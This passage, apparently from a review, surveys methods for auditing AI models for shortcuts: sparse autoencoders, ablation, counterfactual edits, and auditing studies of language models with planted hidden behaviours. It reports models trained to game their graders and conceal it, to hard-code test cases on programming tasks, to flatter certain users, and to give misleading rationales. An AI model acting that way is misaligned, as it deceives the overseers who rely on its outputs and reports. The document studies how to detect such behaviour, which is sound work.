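| Acne, age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The first three rows are convincing because the researchers controlled how useful age was, and the correlation changed as expected. In the heart task, some networks that encoded race less were fairer and just as accurate, so the shortcut had not made the original network more accurate.

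Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the other patients. The networks encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older people. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause, but their result doesn't rule out an effect like the one in the first row. The correlation for acne was 0.18, which missed the usual threshold for significance but is close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut in that row.

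Shortcut testing requires data labeled with the suspected shortcut attribute and the ability to train many networks. Like the retraining experiments in a data audit, it tests a way of building models rather than a particular finished model.

### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

To study a finished model, an auditor can look for a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as a chest drain. The simplest method takes the average activity for films with a drain and subtracts the average for films without one:

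*v* = mean(*z* | drain) − mean(*z* | no drain).

The auditor then calculates how fast the pneumothorax score rises as the activity moves along *v*. TCAV, which produced the concept scores in the 2022 user study, finds the direction with a linear classifier and reports how often moving along it raises the score for a given class. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. However, the auditor has to supply examples of the concept, and when the real shortcut was not among the concepts tested, the scores of the flawed and sound models were similar.

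A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for changing the model's behaviour. Fel and colleagues penalised a bird classifier for relying on the background. Accuracy in the worst group of images was about 90% when they defined the background direction by the difference in averages, and about 80% when they used the direction from a trained probe.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

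*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *d* is a direction, each *a* is the strength of that feature on a particular film, and almost all the strengths are zero. Training makes the sum match the original activity as closely as possible. A person or a language model then looks at the films where a feature is strongest and gives it a name.

Fel and colleagues used this to look for shortcuts in a pneumothorax classifier built on RAD-DINO. In the training data, every film with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no other film did. Their autoencoder turned RAD-DINO's 768 numbers into 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated films with a pneumothorax from films without one, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 how likely each was to mark something other than evidence of the disease. Claude received no labels for drains, but it flagged features for drains,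 ECG leads, side markers, "portable" text and the black strip at the bottom of some films.

The researchers then trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those features. Accuracy on the worst group of films was 33.3% for the ordinary classifier and 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. Several versions trained with the penalty matched or beat the balanced one.

The list of features is more impressive than the repair. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the films from which they calculated the directions and to choose the best settings. An auditor who didn't know the shortcut could therefore have produced the list, but not the repaired classifier.

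### Removing part of the model

Finding a feature for drains shows that the model encodes drains. To test whether it uses them, an auditor can ablate the feature, which means removing its contribution and running the rest of the model as before:

*z*′ = *z* − *a*ₖ*d*ₖ.

If removing the model's internal feature for drains changes the diagnosis on films with drains, and removing random features of the same size does not, the diagnosis depended on that feature.

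In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used ablation to repair a text classifier. It had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers found the features that most affected its output, examined the text that activated each one, and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The classifier then did much better on biographies where gender and profession were unrelated. The researchers relied on a person's judgement of what should matter to choose the features, and didn't need biographies of this kind to do so.

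Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related method to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When prompts included realistic company details and an instruction to be selective, language models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' chains of thought showed no sign of this. They used simple artificial examples to identify directions for race and gender inside the models, then neutralised those directions while the models were making decisions, which usually reduced the differences to below 1%. This is good evidence that the decisions had depended on information along those directions, and it does not rely on the models' stated reasoning.

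Ablation can also produce a null result, which is hard to interpret. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that control which parts of an image a network combines. One of the 144 heads in a standard network concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Filling in that corner with realistic texture shifted some of the head's attention to the lungs. But removing the head from a trained classifier changed only 5% of the diagnoses, at about the same rate whether or not the head had concentrated on the corner. Removing two more heads raised this to 10%, again with no difference between the two groups of X-rays.

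Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal and that testing the model's outputs therefore cannot detect the shortcut. But their results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifier didn't use the text. The attention head already focused on corners in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, before it could have learned any link between text and disease. The obvious check was whether filling in the corner changed the diagnosis, but they report only its effect on the head's attention.

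Ablation worked much better in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), where the researchers had first established that the model was sensitive to an irrelevant detail. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, 140 sets of physics problems, and the problems in each set differed only in such a detail. One set asked for an object's kinetic energy and also mentioned the area of the laboratory floor. The model answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the floor grew from 10 to 80 square metres. In half of the sets, the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65.

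In 20 sets with strong effects, removing four attention heads eliminated nearly all of the drop in the model's confidence, while random changes of the same size eliminated about 2% of it. Removing the heads often overcorrected, so that the detail raised the model's confidence instead. The four heads clearly influence the model's sensitivity to the detail, but removing them doesn't simply restore the calculation that a sound model would perform.

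### Labels, missed features and closed models

Tools that look inside a model can suggest factors that an auditor would not have thought of. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that examined a classifier of chest X-ray notes and flagged the phrase "chest examination" as a sign of "no finding". Notes about healthy patients often mention the examination, while notes about ill patients name the disease. The researchers then used an ordinary counterfactual test to confirm that the phrase influenced the classifier. They added it to every note, which left the correct answers unchanged, and the classifier recognised 2.2% fewer of the notes that reported a finding.

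Feature names need the same scepticism as a model's rationale. A label such as "chest drain crossing the lung" is someone's interpretation of a few images, and it can sound plausible without matching what the feature responds to. The feature might respond to any bright diagonal line, or to drains only in films from one scanner. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) had a separate language model check its labels, which guards against careless naming but doesn't show how the feature affects a diagnosis. An auditor can test a label by editing the film, for example erasing the drain to see whether the feature switches off.

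Some features may also be missing. In the same paper, the autoencoders reproduced at most 94% of the variation in the models' activity, and ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. A shortcut that affects a few films in a hundred could easily be in the part that was not captured. Fel and colleagues chose features by how well they separated the diseased films from the others, which can also miss a feature that matters only in combination with another.

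All these methods except SHAP, which needs only the model's outputs, require access to the weights or internal activity. Outside auditors usually lack that access for commercial VLMs, so a hospital that buys one has to rely on the developer to inspect the model's internals, or test the model by editing the hospital's own films. Another limitation is that most of the medical work above examined image encoders and classifiers that write no rationale. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) is an exception, and the model it examined is much closer to the VLM in the pneumonia case.

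## Comparing the methods on shortcuts that were planted

Suppose a heatmap highlights hospital A's marker, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model yields no feature for it. Either the model relies on the marker and the autoencoder missed it, or the model doesn't and the heatmap raised a false alarm. Researchers plant shortcuts in models so that they know which ones are there and can measure how often each tool makes each mistake. They also need similar models without the shortcut to measure false alarms, since a tool that reports a shortcut in every model would never miss one.

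Planting a shortcut in images is fairly simple. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added noise or a small square to chest X-rays and skin images, so that it was correlated with one diagnosis in the training data but not in the test data. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) used three training sets that differed in how strongly the shortcut was correlated with the label, much as Xing and colleagues did to check their edited films.

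Planted shortcuts are less realistic than natural ones. A planted square is much easier to see than a scanner's noise pattern, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks also exploit cues that people can't perceive. A model may also fail to learn the planted shortcut. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) put rules in prompts, such as an order to treat any medical note containing the word "saffron" as urgent. Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed these rules 85–96% of the time, but a model with 421 million followed them at most 7% of the time, so a tool that found no sign of the rule in the smaller model would have been right.

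### The auditing contest and its successors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model's weights and training data then investigated it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting active sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques in the contest. Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users, and the same people can't repeat the contest once they know the answer.

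Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with a language-model agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. These behaviours are broader than shortcuts, but the models had learned not to disclose them. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

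With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a helper model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. No tool that read or changed the model's internal activity did as well. On the models easiest to audit, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four points.

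An auditor can also fail to use the right evidence when a tool provides it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features related to AI governance helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone.

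All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Some planted behaviours may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the responses meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. This check doesn't overturn AuditBench's main results, because those come from larger models based on Llama, but later users of the benchmark would need to run the same check.

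Szablewski and colleagues found that detecting a planted behaviour depends as much on how it was planted as on the tool used. They trained small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They matched how often the quirk appeared across versions, but the tools' success still differed greatly. An activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. It did so only 10.8% of the time when they had built the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training. Sparse autoencoders gave little useful signal in any version, despite their success in the 2025 contest. Models learn ordinary shortcuts during normal training, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well the oracle would find them.

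### True, missing and misleading rationales

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison closest to the problem of clean rationales. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite facts that the rule did not use. Another language model, acting as auditor, then tried to infer the rule from ten decisions and the output of one tool.

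The table gives the F1 score for naming the facts that the rule used.

| Extra information for the auditor | No explanation training | True rationales | Misleading rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| The model's rationale | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| Gradient | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 63.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |

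The rationales were the most useful source when they were true, but misleading ones left the auditor worse off than having none. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which kind they were reading. The gradient methods worked about equally well in all three groups.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Whether a fact was in the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, after allowing for which fact it was and its value. It explained at most 2.3% for the tools based on autoencoder features or on translating internal activity into words. Those tools mostly showed which facts the model encoded, while the gradient methods showed which facts it used.

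This result may not carry over to X-rays, which don't come with a list of ten named facts. The auditor also couldn't choose the inputs. If it could have changed one fact at a time, a counterfactual test would quickly have exposed the simplest rules.

Planting the rules had also damaged the models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that conversation quality in 80 of the models trained without explanations had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining them by another method restored much of the lost quality. One tool for reading internal activity tended to improve most on the models that recovered most, so some of the failures in *Pando* may be due to this damage.

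Wang and colleagues then planted three shortcuts in a language model that answers medical questions. They trained it only on which answer to choose, not on its reasoning. This is a text version of the experiment that the hint studies lacked.

| Planted shortcut | Models | Biased answers whose reasoning used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patient, lower dose | 61 | 79% |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 59 | 44% |
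| Young patient, more aggressive treatment | 43 | 9% |

An auditing agent could question each model and read its reasoning. It was best at finding the race shortcut and worst at finding the age shortcut, which the rationales usually left out. Across the models, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often they disclosed the shortcut. Some rationales that left out the shortcut may still have been accurate, because the biased answer was sometimes also the medically correct one and the model might have chosen it anyway.

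All three tools for looking inside the models improved the agent's results for race, and they helped most there, where the agent needed them least. For age, steering the model's activity towards "honesty" made the results worse. In one audit, a steered reply included a made-up lithium prescription, and the agent investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium without testing age.

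*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions.

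They suggest that a planted behaviour is conspicuous because it often shows up as a concept that is missing from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so an auditor learns little from seeing it in the model's activity. But the study allowed the tools only to read that activity, so its results aren't evidence against ablation. An auditor who can query the model could edit the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

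### Thirteen detectors on the same embeddings

Cajas and colleagues compared detectors that all work on embeddings. To plant a shortcut, they generated lists of random numbers to serve as embeddings and shifted a few positions in opposite directions for two groups of patients. Five of the 12 detectors they ran on this data reported a shortcut when the shift was small, and eight did when it was large. The other four never reported one. Three detectors report shortcuts even when there are none, so the researchers also tried requiring at least seven to agree. This rule removed the false alarms but missed the smallest shift.

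The chest X-rays had no planted shortcuts, so agreement between detectors was the only evidence that a detection was correct. The detectors agreed more about sex than about race. Linear probes detected sex in most of the models but never detected race, while a clustering method flagged both in every model. Cajas and colleagues infer that the models encode race in a form that linear probes miss.

The evidence for that is weak. For RAD-DINO on one of the two X-ray datasets, five detectors flagged race. Three of them always raise false alarms, and a fourth raised them on artificial data with 512 numbers per image, fewer than RAD-DINO's 768. That leaves only the clustering method. Kim and colleagues did use linear probes to detect race in chest X-ray models. The probes in this study may have missed it because of the small samples, the grouping of all non-White patients in one dataset, or the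 threshold for reporting a shortcut.

Results on the planted data also poorly predicted how the detectors behaved on real X-rays. Two detectors that caught every artificial shortcut, even the weakest, found no shortcuts based on sex, age or race in the full X-ray datasets.

### The method families side by side

None of these studies compared all five families of methods on the same models, so the table also includes results from tests of single methods.

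| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Must someone name the shortcut first? | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rationale | Disclosed | The model's text | No | A chest drain that the text mentions but the answer didn't depend on | A marker that decided the answer but isn't in the text |
| Data audit | Available | Training data and records | Usually; partial-input baselines are an exception | A link that the model never learned | An unrecorded feature, or one that matters only in combination |
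| Counterfactual test | Used | Ability to edit inputs and query the model | Usually | An edit that also changed something else | A second cue that the edit left in place |
| Heatmap | Where the output is sensitive, which is a clue to use | Usually the weights | No, but someone has to recognise it | A conspicuous tag that the model ignores | A pattern across the whole image, or a shortcut inside the lungs |
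| Internal features | Encoded; used only if changing the feature changes the answer | Weights or internal activity | For probes, yes; for sparse autoencoders, no | Information that the model encodes but doesn't use | A feature that the tool failed to capture or mislabelled |

If a partial-input baseline finds no shortcut, that is weak evidence that there is none, because such a baseline gives only a lower bound on the available information (*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, 2026).

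Methods that can suggest an unsuspected shortcut can't confirm that the model uses it, so an audit usually needs at least two methods. *Text Over Image* (2026) tests models that judge whether medical images are synthetic. A language model first flags suspicious fields in the image's metadata. Software then replaces each flagged value with "Unknown" and confirms a shortcut only if the tested model's verdict changes. The software queries the tested model once with each version, so a verdict that changed by chance could also count as confirmation.

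### One audit from start to finish

The following audit of the pneumonia model is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. The developer has shared the training films and the image encoder. The auditor reads 200 rationales, and all of them cite only legitimate features. The auditor learns little from them because nobody knows how often this model would disclose a shortcut, and so turns to the data.

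Pneumonia appears on 30% of hospital A's films and 5% of hospital B's. The model could therefore use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, so the auditor next checks whether the model encodes which hospital a film came from.

The auditor trains separate probes on films with and without pneumonia, as in G-AUDIT. The probes identify the hospital on 97% of new films, so the model encodes the hospital, but its diagnoses may not depend on it. The marker is the obvious feature to test first because it is easy to swap.

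For the marker swap, the auditor picks 200 of A's films on which the model diagnosed pneumonia from a faint opacity, since an obvious one might hide the marker's effect. Replacing A's marker with B's changes 6 answers, and replacing a random patch of the same size changes 5, so the marker on its own has almost no effect.

New probes, trained on films with the markers blacked out, still identify the hospital 96% of the time. An auditor who stopped before this test would clear the model, but it could be recognising hospital A from the rest of the image. The next edit therefore has to cover more than the marker.

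In the wider edit, the auditor uses a generative model to give each film B's marker, brightness, noise and borders while leaving the anatomy unchanged. As a control, the same generative model redraws each film in A's style.

| Change to the 200 films from A | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| B's marker | 6 |
| Random patch | 5 |
| B's marker and image style | 62 |
| Redrawn in A's style | 11 |

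Of these films, the model's answer changed on 54 only with B's style, on 3 only with A's and on 8 with both. McNemar's statistic is (54 − 3)²/(54 + 3), or about 46, far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The edit might have erased some of the opacities, so a radiologist examines the 62 films whose answers changed with B's style and still sees the opacity in 58. Even without the other four films, far more answers changed than in the control. The reverse edit, which gives B's films A's style, also produces many new diagnoses of pneumonia, so the model is using the hospital's image style.

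The original rationales for the 62 films all cite the opacity, and none mentions the hospital or the image style. After the edit, 40 of the new rationales describe clear lungs, but the radiologist still sees the opacity on 37 of those 40 films. The style therefore affected the description of the lungs as well as the diagnosis.

Editing the brightness, noise or borders separately changes at most 15 answers, but editing brightness and noise together changes 49. Standardising the brightness alone would leave much of the problem in place, so the developer retrains the model on data with equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. On 200 new films, the wider edit now changes 13 answers and the control changes 11. The auditor also erases the opacities to check that the new model still responds to them.

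The retrained model may still use other shortcuts, such as the link between portable films and pneumonia within hospital A, so the auditor's next edit would have to change the scanner type.
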